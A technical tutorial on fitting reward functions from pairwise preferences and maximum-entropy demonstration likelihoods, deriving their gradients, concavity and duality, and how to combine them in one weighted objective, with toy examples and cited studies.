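# Learning a reward function from pairwise preferences and maximum-entropy likelihoods together: objectives, gradients and conflicts

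## What do preferences and demonstrations each say about a reward function?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. It produces a *reward function*, r, which gives each behaviour or answer a number that is higher for better ones. Engineers use r to train a *policy*, a rule or model that produces behaviour, such as a robot controller or a language model. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries different behaviours and the training procedure shifts it towards those that earned a high reward.

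People supply evidence about a reward function in two main forms. A *demonstration* is a behaviour or answer that a person or expert produced, taken as evidence of what is good. A *preference pair* is two candidates with a label for the better one. The standard statistical models are Bradley–Terry for pairs and maximum entropy (MaxEnt) for demonstrations. Given a reward function, each model assigns a probability to what the person did. The *likelihood* is that probability viewed as a function of the reward, with the data held fixed. Fitting a reward means searching for the one that maximises the likelihood.

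### Why learn a reward at all

Designers can write rewards by hand, and often do in simulators. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose reward adds terms for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for effort. The designer has to decide how much effort a metre of progress is worth, and a bad decision can lead to *reward hacking*, where the policy scores highly in a way the designer never intended.

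For a chatbot, the difficulty starts with writing the reward function, because nobody has a formula for a tactful answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the technique of training on human judgements to problems of this kind, where people can recognise what they want but cannot specify it.

### What the evidence looks like

A demonstration for a robot is a recorded route, such as the path an operator steers it along from the door to the charging point. The best-known early data set of such routes came from human drivers. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses recordings of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, made over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles and divided into about 13,000 trips. It describes each route by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.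 This list of measured properties is a *feature vector*, φ. The simplest reward is linear in φ, r = θ·φ, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so learning the reward means learning the weights θ.

A preference pair for a vehicle might be two short clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first clip, the car heads for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The usual practice is to score a clip by the sum of its rewards, which favours the first clip because the car has not yet hit anything. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second. They propose scoring a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, and in their experiments this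 predicted human preferences better than the sum did. The modeller therefore has to choose how to define a candidate's reward. Below, r(i) is the single number the modeller assigns to candidate i, however it is defined.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a chatbot example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a good answer, which advises the student to acknowledge the delay, apologise and propose a new deadline. The preference pair ranks that answer above one that advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The polite answer appears in both data sets, but only the preference pair also identifies a worse answer.

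A preference pair includes the rejected option, but a demonstration shows only what the person did, so the modeller has to decide what they could have done instead. The *candidate set* is the list of options that the modeller writes down for a demonstration. The *choice set* is the list the person really considered, which may be shorter or simply different. For example, a taxi driver does not consider every legal path through Pittsburgh. The *comparison set* is whatever the chosen item is compared with, either one alternative or a whole candidate set, and a *negative* is any member of it other than the chosen item.

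A toy example with two features and three candidates is enough to show most of what follows:

- A = (1,0)
- B = (0,1)
- C = (0,0)

The features could be "polite" and "brief". A would then be a polite, long-winded answer, B a brief, curt one, and C neither polite nor brief. With weights θ = (2,1), the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

### From pairs to menus to rankings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive worth π and sets

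P(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

Writing r(i) for the logarithm of π(i) turns this into

P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

σ is the *logistic function*, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two rewards are equal. In the toy example, A beats B with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and beats C with probability σ(2), about 0.88.

Ernst Zermelo first published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928, to rate chess players (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Ralph Bradley and M. E. Terry rediscovered it in 1952 while working on taste tests. Food scientists had reason to distrust numerical scores, because the gap between two samples' scores would shrink when a third, better sample was added. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, quotes two of them on this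 "rubber yardstick". A judge who is asked only which of two samples is better doesn't need a numerical scale.

A single reward function fitted to people who disagree may not describe any of them. In an example from the 1952 paper, reprinted in Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982), two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 only once in ten comparisons. The fitted worths were 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47, so the model predicts that diet 1 beats diet 2 one time in ten. The second judge liked diet 1 best (0.53, 0.30, 0.17). Fitting the model to both judges' choices together gives diet 2 the highest worth, 0.43, although it tied with diet 3 for the first judge and came second for the other.

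R. Duncan Luce extended the idea from pairs to menus of any size in 1959. His *choice rule* says that from a set S a person picks i with probability

P(i from S) = exp r(i) / Σ exp r(k), summing over every k in S.

This operation, exponentiating the rewards and dividing each result by the sum of the results, is a *softmax*. With only two items in S, it reduces to Bradley–Terry. Economists know the same rule as the multinomial logit model, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*.

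| Candidate | Features φ | Reward, θ = (2,1) | Chance of being picked from {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,0) | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | (0,1) | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | (0,0) | 0 | 0.09 |

Luce derived the formula from the axiom that the chance of picking an item from a small menu is its chance on the full menu, rescaled so that the chances on the small menu add up to one. Hamilton and colleagues give the short proof that choice probabilities obey this axiom if and only if worths of the above kind exist. The axiom has a strong consequence, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. In the table, A is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as B, and deleting C leaves that ratio unchanged. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) treat this independence as the property that characterises Luce's model. Critics object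 to it because real choosers do not always comply.

The same formulas can also be derived by assuming that the person perceives each reward with some random error and takes whichever option looks best at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (also called the double exponential), the result is exactly Luce's rule. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other error distributions give identical predictions for pairs, but only the double exponential agrees with Luce once people also choose from triples. So a perfect Bradley–Terry fit to pairs does not guarantee that the same rewards will predict choices from a longer menu. Any method that fits pairs and menus with one reward has to assume that they will.

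The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a full ranking as a series of Luce choices, first of the best option overall, then of the best that remains, and so on. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. According to Goodman and Nguyen, the model follows from Luce's axiom and a further postulate of his about how people rank.

### Maximum entropy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The task has no unique answer. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed instead finding a policy whose expected features equal the average features of the demonstrations, a condition called *feature matching*. When the true reward is linear in the features, such a policy earns the same average reward as the demonstrations, whatever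 the true weights are. But feature matching is also ambiguous, because many distributions over behaviours can have the same average features.

Ziebart and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. They chose the distribution with the highest *entropy* among all those that satisfy the known constraints. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. Any other choice would favour some behaviours without support from the data.

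The toy example shows the principle if one measures only the first feature. Suppose that half the demonstrations are A, so that the average of the feature is 0.5. Every distribution that gives A a half then matches, however B and C divide the rest. Maximum entropy gives them a quarter each, because the measured feature does not distinguish them. (With both features measured there is no slack: the two averages fix the probabilities of A and B, and C takes what is left.)

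The general solution takes only a few lines. Attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraint and another, μ, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, then set the derivative with respect to each p(i) to zero. The result is −log p(i) − 1 + θ·φ(i) + μ = 0, and therefore

p(i) = exp(θ·φ(i)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(θ·φ(k)) over the candidate set.

Z is the *partition function*, the sum of exponentiated rewards, which normalises the probabilities. The reward weights θ are the Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature whose average the distribution has to match. The formula is Luce's rule with a linear reward. Luce derived the rule from an assumption about how people choose, whereas Ziebart and colleagues assumed nothing beyond the feature averages. They also note that maximising entropy under these constraints gives the same θ as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under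 the softmax, which is why one can speak of a MaxEnt likelihood.

The MaxEnt model applies a softmax over whole routes, and Ziebart and colleagues compare it with a model that applies one at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The junction model gives the lone route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while the MaxEnt model gives each route a third. On 7,403 held-out taxi trips, the MaxEnt model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3 per cent for the junction model and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The gains are modest but statistically significant. The exact derivation assumes that actions have predictable results, as turning at a junction does; where outcomes are random, the 2008 paper uses an approximation.

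### What both likelihoods leave undetermined

Adding 5 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves their differences unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same. In the softmax, the numerator and denominator both gain a factor of e^5, which cancels. We can therefore learn from either kind of data only whether a candidate is better than its comparison set, not whether it is good in absolute terms. For a chatbot, the constant can vary between questions, since both likelihoods compare answers to the same question. Bradley and Terry removed this freedom by making the worths add up to one; Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference option also works. In the toy example, C is that option, because its features are (0,0) and its reward is therefore zero under every θ.

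The constant has to be added to each candidate's total reward. If it is added to every step of a route instead, longer routes receive more of it. Ziebart and colleagues could estimate a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment because their routes differed in the number of segments. Knox and colleagues compare clips of equal length, so a penalty per step would cancel.

The scale of the reward is also undetermined. Both models have a more general form in which a *rationality coefficient*, β, multiplies every reward inside the softmax. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, their choices follow the reward more closely. Only the product of β and r affects the probabilities, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with β = 0.5. We therefore can't distinguish a steady judge with mild tastes from an erratic judge with strong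 ones by their choices alone. Most authors set β to 1 and let the size of the reward absorb it. Zeng and colleagues, like many who write on language models, instead *divide* the reward by β, so a high β means the choices follow the reward loosely.

When the data are unanimous, the reward scale has no finite estimate. Bradley observed that if one item wins all its comparisons, its fitted worth is 1 and every other worth is 0, which corresponds to an infinite gap in reward. The same happens with MaxEnt when every demonstration is A, because matching the average features (1,0) requires P(A) = 1, which no finite θ achieves.

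Fixing β at 1 is a harmless convention when there is one data set and one likelihood, but not when another term depends on the same reward. Knox and colleagues note in a footnote that rescaling the reward to suit the preference data may then interfere with the other term, whereas changing β inside the preference model does not affect it. A person may well be careful when comparing two clips but clumsy when steering a robot, in which case no single β is right for both.

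## What gradient does each likelihood produce, and how are they related?

Software that fits a reward starts from some θ, often zero, and repeatedly moves it a small step along the *gradient*, the direction that raises the log-likelihood fastest. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight. Comparing the two likelihoods' gradients shows how a single observation changes the reward under each. Throughout this section β = 1, and the reward is linear, r = θ·φ, until the discussion of neural networks.

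### The gradient of a preference pair

Call the winner of a pair w and the loser l. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of the label is log σ(x), where x = r(w) − r(l) = θ·(φ_w − φ_l). The derivative of log σ(x) with respect to x is 1 − σ(x), which equals σ(−x). The derivative of x with respect to θ is φ_w − φ_l. The chain rule multiplies the two:

∇ log P(w beats l) = σ(r(l) − r(w)) (φ_w − φ_l).

The difference φ_w − φ_l sets the gradient's direction, so a step along it raises the weights of features the winner has more of and lowers the weights of features the loser has more of. The factor in front is the probability the model gave to the opposite result, so it is larger when the label is more surprising.

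With θ = (2,1), the model assigns probability 0.73 to A beating B. If A wins, the gradient is 0.27 × (1,−1). If B wins, it is 0.73 × (−1,1), which is 2.7 times as long. A labelling mistake therefore has the most influence when the model assigns a high probability to the correct label, although the factor multiplying the vector (0.27 or 0.73 here) never exceeds 1.

### The gradient of a demonstration

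The MaxEnt log-likelihood of a demonstrated candidate d is

log p(d) = θ·φ_d − log Z.

The derivative of θ·φ_d is φ_d. For log Z, the chain rule gives 1/Z times the derivative of Z, and the derivative of Z is Σ exp(θ·φ_j) φ_j. Dividing each exponential by Z turns it into the probability p_j, so

∇ log p(d) = φ_d − Σ p_j φ_j.

The gradient of the maximum-entropy log-likelihood is the demonstrated features minus the expected features under the model. With θ = (2,1) and the candidate set {A, B, C}, the expected features are (0.67, 0.24). If the person demonstrates A, whose features are (1,0), the gradient is (0.33, −0.24). A step along it increases the weight on politeness and decreases the weight on brevity.

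Averaging the gradient over many demonstrations replaces φ_d with the average demonstrated features. The gradient is then zero exactly when the model's expected features equal that average, a condition called feature matching. The sum over j can be hard to compute because the set of candidate routes or sentences is usually too large to list, so many methods estimate the sum from samples.

### A demonstration as a set of weighted pairs

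The two gradients look different, but one line of algebra brings them together. The probabilities p_j add up to one, so φ_d is the same as Σ p_j φ_d, and

φ_d − Σ p_j φ_j = Σ p_j (φ_d − φ_j).

The MaxEnt gradient is a sum of pairwise differences between the demonstration d and each candidate, weighted by the candidate's probability under the model. The term for d itself is zero. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this form to analyse preferences and demonstrations with the same tools.

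If the candidate set contains only d and one negative, l, the sum has a single term, p_l (φ_d − φ_l), where p_l = σ(r(l) − r(d)). This is the Bradley–Terry gradient with d as the winner. Zeng and colleagues accordingly describe reward learning from preferences as the special case of inverse reinforcement learning with two actions.

A Bradley–Terry fit also matches features. At its maximum, the average features of the winners equal the average that the model expects winners to have. For example, if politeness is one of the features and the polite answer wins 70 of 100 pairs, each with one polite and one rude answer, the fitted probabilities of the polite answers winning must add up to 70.

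With more than two candidates, the negatives share a limited amount of weight. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p_d, so the total is always below one. The whole set of negatives in fact acts like one composite opponent, because the softmax can be rewritten as

p(d) = σ(r(d) − R), where R = log Σ exp r(j), summing over the negatives only.

At θ = 0, B and C together have R = log 2, and A's probability is σ(−log 2), or one third.

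A modeller could instead treat a demonstration as the winner of a separate Bradley–Terry comparison against each negative. The weight on φ_d − φ_j would be σ(r(j) − r(d)), which equals p_j / (p_j + p_d). This weight depends only on the two candidates in the pair, so the other negatives no longer affect it.

Suppose the person demonstrates A and θ = 0. With the set {A, B}, both methods give the gradient (1/2, −1/2). With {A, B, C}, MaxEnt gives (2/3, −1/3), while the pairwise gradients for A over B and A over C sum to (1, −1/2). These two gradients point in the same direction because B and C have the same reward. The directions differ when B and C have different rewards, as at θ = (0, 2), where B has a reward of 2 and A and C have zero.

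| θ | Method | Weight on φ_A − φ_B | Weight on φ_A − φ_C | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | MaxEnt | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0.67, −0.33) |
| (0,0) | Separate pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | (1.00, −0.50) |
| (0,2) | MaxEnt | 0.79 | 0.11 | (0.89, −0.79) |
| (0,2) | Separate pairs | 0.88 | 0.50 | (1.38, −0.88) |

Under MaxEnt, raising B's reward cuts C's weight from 0.33 to 0.11, even though the rewards of A and C stay the same. Under separate pairs, C's weight stays at 0.50. MaxEnt therefore concentrates weight on the negatives to which the model currently assigns the highest rewards.

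If people choose by a softmax over the candidate set, both methods still converge to the same θ with enough data. At the true θ, people demonstrate candidate i with probability p_i, and each such demonstration adds p_j / (p_i + p_j) times φ_i − φ_j to the pairwise gradient. They demonstrate candidate j with probability p_j, and each of those demonstrations adds p_i / (p_i + p_j) times φ_j − φ_i. Both terms have expected weight p_i p_j / (p_i + p_j), so they cancel on average. When no θ reproduces people's choices exactly, the methods usually give different values of θ, and only MaxEnt is guaranteed to match the demonstrations' average features.

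### Concavity and separable data

A gradient tells us which way is up, but not whether the climb ends at the best θ. For that we need the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as θ moves. For a pair, the matrix of second derivatives is

−σ(x) σ(−x) (φ_w − φ_l)(φ_w − φ_l)ᵀ.

For a demonstration, only the expected features depend on θ. Differentiating them gives minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model:

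−Σ p_j (φ_j − m)(φ_j − m)ᵀ, where m = Σ p_k φ_k.

The covariance is also the sum of p_j p_k (φ_j − φ_k)(φ_j − φ_k)ᵀ over all pairs of candidates j, k. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry expression.

Along any direction v in the space of weights, the curvature of the MaxEnt log-likelihood is minus the variance of v·φ, and that of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is minus a positive number times a square. Neither can be positive, so both functions are *concave*, and any θ with a zero gradient is a global maximum. The curvature can still be zero along some directions, where the data leave θ undetermined.

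Neither matrix depends on which candidate the person chose. A comparison is informative when its candidates have different features and the model gives them similar probabilities of being chosen. The factor σ(x)σ(−x) is 0.25 when the rewards are equal, about 0.20 at a gap of 1 and less than 0.01 at a gap of 5.

Concavity doesn't guarantee that the maximum is at a finite θ. Suppose some θ ranks every winner above its loser. Doubling θ then doubles every gap and makes every label more probable, however large θ already is. Statisticians call such data *separable*. The earlier case of an item that wins every comparison is extreme, and data can be separable without such an item. Weights can also grow without limit when the model is fitted to demonstrations. If half the demonstrations are A, half are B and none is C, their average features are (1/2, 1/2). The model can match that average only by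 giving C a probability of zero, which drives both weights to infinity.

In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the condition for a finite solution in the Bradley–Terry model where every item has its own free reward. For every division of the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. In the example just given, C never beats A or B, so the division into {A, B} and {C} violates this condition. When the rewards come from features, the condition is that there is no direction v along which every winner scores at least as high as its loser and at least one winner scores strictly higher. The same condition applies to MaxEnt, with demonstrations as the winners and all their negatives as the losers.

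Separable data are common when there are many features. If the feature differences of all the pairs are linearly independent, some θ gives every winner a lead of exactly 1, however the pairs are labelled. In practice the weights grow slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, because the gradient shrinks as the gaps grow. The final scale of the reward therefore depends on when training stopped. Modellers can avoid this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared length of θ, or by capping its length.

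### How quickly the estimates improve with data

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in fixed features and cap the length of θ. In a language model, these features could be the output of the network with its last layer removed. With n pairs and d features, they show that the error in the estimated θ shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), measured along the directions that the comparisons cover. The bound also depends on the smallest curvature that the cap allows. This curvature, σ(x)σ(−x), falls exponentially as the reward gap x widens, so a looser cap makes the guarantee much weaker.

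OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 to follow instructions, using rankings of K answers. It split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine answers became 36 comparisons. These pairs are not independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so comparing A with C adds no evidence, but the split likelihood counts it as extra evidence.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true θ if people rank by the Plackett–Luce model. With enough data, the full-ranking likelihood gives an estimate with lower variance, but this advantage is guaranteed only if people follow the model. In simulations with three features, rankings of four or nine answers, and between 10 and 500 samples, the full-ranking likelihood had the smaller error as the sample grew, and its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four. Their proved finite-sample bound is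 worse for the full ranking by a factor of K², though they suspect their analysis is loose.

Zhu and colleagues use the same method of proof to derive what they describe as the first bound on the amount of data that MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning needs. The proof treats a demonstrated route as the top choice among all possible routes from the same starting point, and it assumes that actions have predictable results. The bound has the same form as the one for pairs, multiplied by the number of possible routes. With three exits at each of 20 junctions, there are about 3.5 billion routes. The bound proves that the error vanishes as the amount of data grows, but with so many routes it guarantees almost nothing for a data set of realistic size. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairs, one for every alternative route, could improve this part of the analysis.

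An estimate that converges in this sense can still lead to bad decisions. One constructed example has four actions with true rewards −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The data contain many comparisons between actions 1 and 2, but only one between actions 2 and 3. Action 2 wins that comparison by luck with probability 0.27. If it does, the fitted reward gives a positive weight to a feature that only actions 1 and 2 have, and a policy that maximizes this reward picks action 1 or 2. More comparisons between actions 1 and 2 can't correct the mistake, because both have the feature and it cancels. The average loss stays above 0.1 however large the data set is.

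To fix this, they score each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. Action 4 scores well because the many comparisons accurately measure its only feature. The loss then shrinks as the amount of data grows.

### Why maximum entropy and maximum likelihood give the same weights

The reward weights were Lagrange multipliers in the derivation of MaxEnt, and here they are parameters that maximise a likelihood. *Duality* links these two roles by turning a maximisation under constraints into a minimisation over the multipliers.

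Write H(p) for the entropy of a distribution p over the candidates, and f for the average demonstrated features. The maximum-entropy problem is to maximise H(p) subject to Σ p_j φ_j = f. Its Lagrangian is

H(p) + θ·(Σ p_j φ_j − f).

For a fixed θ, the softmax is the distribution that makes this expression largest. Under the softmax, log p_j = θ·φ_j − log Z, so the entropy is H(p) = log Z − θ·Σ p_j φ_j. Substituting it into the Lagrangian cancels the expected features and leaves

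log Z − θ·f.

This is the *dual function*, which equals the negative average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so minimising it over θ maximises the likelihood. At the solution, the highest entropy that the constraints allow equals the negative of the highest average log-likelihood.

This holds in the toy example. When half the demonstrations are A and the modeller measures only politeness, the probabilities found earlier (1/2, 1/4 and 1/4) have an entropy of 1.04. The average log-likelihood is half of log(1/2) plus half of log(1/4), which is −1.04.

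In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive an algorithm from this duality. It alternates between finding the best distribution for the current θ and moving θ by the gap between demonstrated and expected features. They prove that a gradient descent step on the dual function is the same as a gradient ascent step on the log-likelihood.

Duality also gives a reason to use the softmax without assuming that people choose by it. Suppose an adversary picks the true distribution from all those with the observed feature averages. Gleave and Toyer note that predicting with the maximum-entropy distribution then minimises the expected log loss, the average of −log p over what actually happens. This is a good argument for using the model as a cautious predictor of behaviour, but interpreting the multipliers as a measure of what the person values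 requires an assumption about how people choose.

### When the reward is a neural network

A neural network computes r from the raw candidate, and θ is the list of all its internal parameters. The chain rule puts the gradient of the reward, ∇r, where the features used to be:

- Bradley–Terry: σ(r(l) − r(w)) (∇r(w) − ∇r(l))
- MaxEnt: ∇r(d) − Σ p_j ∇r(j)

For a linear reward, ∇r = φ, so the gradients reduce to the earlier formulas. The gradient can still be rewritten in terms of weighted pairs when the reward is nonlinear, because this only requires the probabilities to sum to one. With two candidates, the two likelihoods still have identical gradients.

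When the reward is a neural network, the log-likelihood is not generally concave. Its second derivatives include the network's curvature, which can have either sign, so a point with zero gradient may be only a local maximum or not a maximum at all. The duality argument also fails, because it needs a fixed list of features to match. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge that the maximum-entropy justification no longer holds for a non-linear reward, but observe that the method still seems to work well in practice.

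*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses both gradients in one update for language models. For a preference pair, the update multiplies ∇r(w) − ∇r(l) by 1 − σ(r(w) − r(l)), as above. For a demonstration, it draws one answer from the current policy and uses the unweighted difference ∇r(demonstrated answer) − ∇r(drawn answer).

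The missing factor makes the demonstration term look stronger than it is. If the policy matches the softmax, it draws answer j with probability p_j, so averaging over draws weights each answer by p_j. When the policy is already likely to produce the demonstrated answer, many draws will be that answer and contribute zero. If the policy lags behind the reward, the weights are wrong, so Li and colleagues update the policy before each reward step.

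### Trajectories in a random environment

When actions have uncertain results, a recorded trajectory reflects both the person's choices and their luck. A softmax over whole trajectories can fail to separate the two. The simplest extension of MaxEnt multiplies the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the probability of the chance events along it. Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the modeled behavior risk-seeking.

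Suppose a driver can take a safe road with a reward of 1, or a shortcut that earns 2 half the time and −10 otherwise. The safe road has weight e^1, or 2.72, and the shortcut's two outcomes have a total weight of ½e^2 + ½e^(−10), or 3.69. The model therefore predicts that the driver will take the shortcut 58 per cent of the time, although its average reward is −4. Making the bad outcome worse hardly changes the prediction, because that outcome already adds almost nothing to the total weight. If the model were fitted to a careful driver's choices, it could not explain them by a strong dislike of crashes, and would have to distort some other part of the reward.

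*Maximum causal entropy*, which Brian Ziebart proposed in 2010, corrects this. It adds up the entropy of each action given only what the person knows when they take it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the effect as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment's own randomness. The solution is a softmax at each step:

- Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + the expected value of V at the next state
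- V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over the actions
- P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here s is the current state, Q is the value of taking action a in s, and V is the value of being in s. The model now averages over chance outcomes before it exponentiates. The shortcut has a value of −4 and the safe road a value of 1, so the driver takes the shortcut with probability σ(−5), or 0.7 per cent.

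When actions have predictable results, these equations recover the softmax over whole routes. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of them share a stretch that leads to a junction with two good continuations. Having two continuations instead of one raises the junction's V by log 2, so the driver takes the shared stretch two thirds of the time, and each route again has a probability of one third.

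The gradient is still the demonstrated features minus the expected features, but the expectation now comes from running the step-by-step policy in the real environment. This matches maximum likelihood exactly only if chance events occur in the demonstrations at their true rates. In a small data set, a few lucky journeys can skew the average features, and Gleave and Toyer treat the equality as an approximation that improves with more data.

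The reward also becomes harder to identify, because under a trajectory model some changes to the reward cancel over time. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can add any function of the current state to the reward and subtract that function's expected discounted value at the next state without changing the policy.

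When a language model adds a given word to a given text, the result is always the same longer text. The only randomness is in the choice of words, so the softmax over whole answers applies directly and the causal version is unnecessary.

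## How are the two likelihoods combined into one objective?

The most direct way to use both kinds of data is to add the two log-likelihoods and search for the reward that maximises the total. With n_D demonstrations and n_P preference pairs, the joint objective is

L(θ) = (1/n_D) Σ log p(d) + λ (1/n_P) Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

The first sum runs over the demonstrations and the second over the pairs. λ is the weight on the preference term, and the demonstration term has weight 1. With a linear reward, the gradient is the same weighted sum of the two gradients derived above:

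∇L(θ) = (average demonstrated features − expected features) + λ × the average of σ(r(l) − r(w)) (φ_w − φ_l).

At θ = (2,1), one demonstration of A from {A, B, C} contributes (0.33, −0.24) to the gradient, and one pair in which A beat C contributes 0.12 × (1,0). Weighting the pair's contribution by λ = 2 gives a total gradient of (0.57, −0.24).

Both terms are concave when the reward is linear, so their sum is concave. A second data set can also stop the weights from growing without limit. In the earlier example with demonstrations of A and B but none of C, adding one pair in which C beats A makes the solution finite, because the joint weights diverge only if a single direction separates both data sets.

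### What λ means

Because both terms are averages, λ = 1 gives the two data sets the same total weight whatever their sizes. With 10 demonstrations and 1,000 pairs, each demonstration counts 100 times as much as each pair. Summing the log-likelihoods instead of averaging them gives every observation the same weight. Dividing that sum by n_D gives the objective above with λ = n_P/n_D, which is 100 here.

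Li and colleagues use this weighting when they analyse their method. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) also weight each source by its size in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. They reason that someone with 1,000 preferences and one demonstration would probably care more about fitting the preferences. Notation varies between papers. Li and colleagues put a weight w₁ on the demonstration term, so λ = 1/w₁, while Zeng and colleagues put a weight on each term, so λ is the ratio of the two.

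Observations can differ in influence even when each is counted once. If a demonstrator picks one of a million routes and the reward starts at zero, the log-likelihood of that choice is −13.8, compared with −0.69 for a choice between two options. The difference is reasonable because picking one route out of a million reveals more than picking one out of two. But the modeller chose the set of a million candidates, and the demonstrator may have considered only five routes.

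In practice, engineers often tune λ instead of deriving it. In one experiment, Li and colleagues had about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 pairs, so deriving λ from these counts would give about 0.3. For a variant of their method in which the language model itself defines the reward, they tried values of w₁ equivalent to a λ of 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

The weighted sum is a true joint log-likelihood only under three conditions:

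- The observations are independent once the reward is known, so that their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add.
- The same reward lies behind both data sets.
- The rationality coefficient β of each data set is known.

Under these conditions, the correct λ is n_P/n_D. Any other value counts each pair more or less than once. For example, doubling λ has the same effect on the estimate as duplicating every pair, which makes the preferences look more certain than they are.

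λ also cannot do the job of β. It multiplies the log-likelihood from outside and decides how strongly the preferences pull on the reward, whereas β sits inside the softmax and decides which reward gap they pull towards.

### Both kinds of data as choices from a set

The product of probabilities is a special case of a more general scheme. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ translates each option into a behaviour that the reward can score. The probability of the choice is

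P(c given r and C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(k))), summing over every k in C.

For a preference pair, C contains the two clips on the screen, and for a demonstration it contains every route the person could have taken. In both cases the options are already behaviours, so ψ changes nothing. Preferences and demonstrations therefore differ only in C and β.

The grounding function matters for less obvious feedback, such as switching a robot off. The person can press the off button or leave it alone. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone corresponds to the path the robot was about to take. The person's choice therefore yields a preference pair.

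If the signals are independent given the reward, the probability of n signals is the product of n such softmaxes, each with its own set C_i, grounding ψ_i and coefficient β_i. Taking logarithms gives the joint objective with λ = n_P/n_D.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason to expect a softmax. If a person settles for options whose reward is, on average, within ε of the best, the maximum-entropy distribution that meets this condition is a softmax. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

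When β is very large, the person always picks the best option, and each choice becomes a set of inequalities. In the toy example, a preference for A over B implies θ₁ ≥ θ₂. A demonstration of A from {A, B, C} also implies θ₁ ≥ 0, because A must be at least as good as C. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a robot that has to reach a goal without walking on a rug. In their comparison, both paths end at the goal, so the choice gives information about the rug but not the goal. The demonstration also gives information about the goal, because some of the paths the person could have taken miss it.

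This extra information depends on a choice set that nobody observed, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the modeller may get such an implicit set wrong.

The independence assumption can also fail. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) keeps the person's demonstration as one of the options in later comparisons. This gives the person at least one reasonable option to choose, but a habit that does not reflect the reward can then affect both kinds of data. People also decide which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct its path, and the product formula leaves out that choice. Jeon and colleagues propose modelling it as a further softmax over the types of feedback.

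### From the full set to a pair

If preferences and demonstrations come from the same reward, the softmax over the full candidate set should also predict the result of a comparison between two of its members. Independence of irrelevant alternatives supplies the link, because the odds between w and l stay the same when only those two are on offer:

P(w beats l) = p(w) / (p(w) + p(l)).

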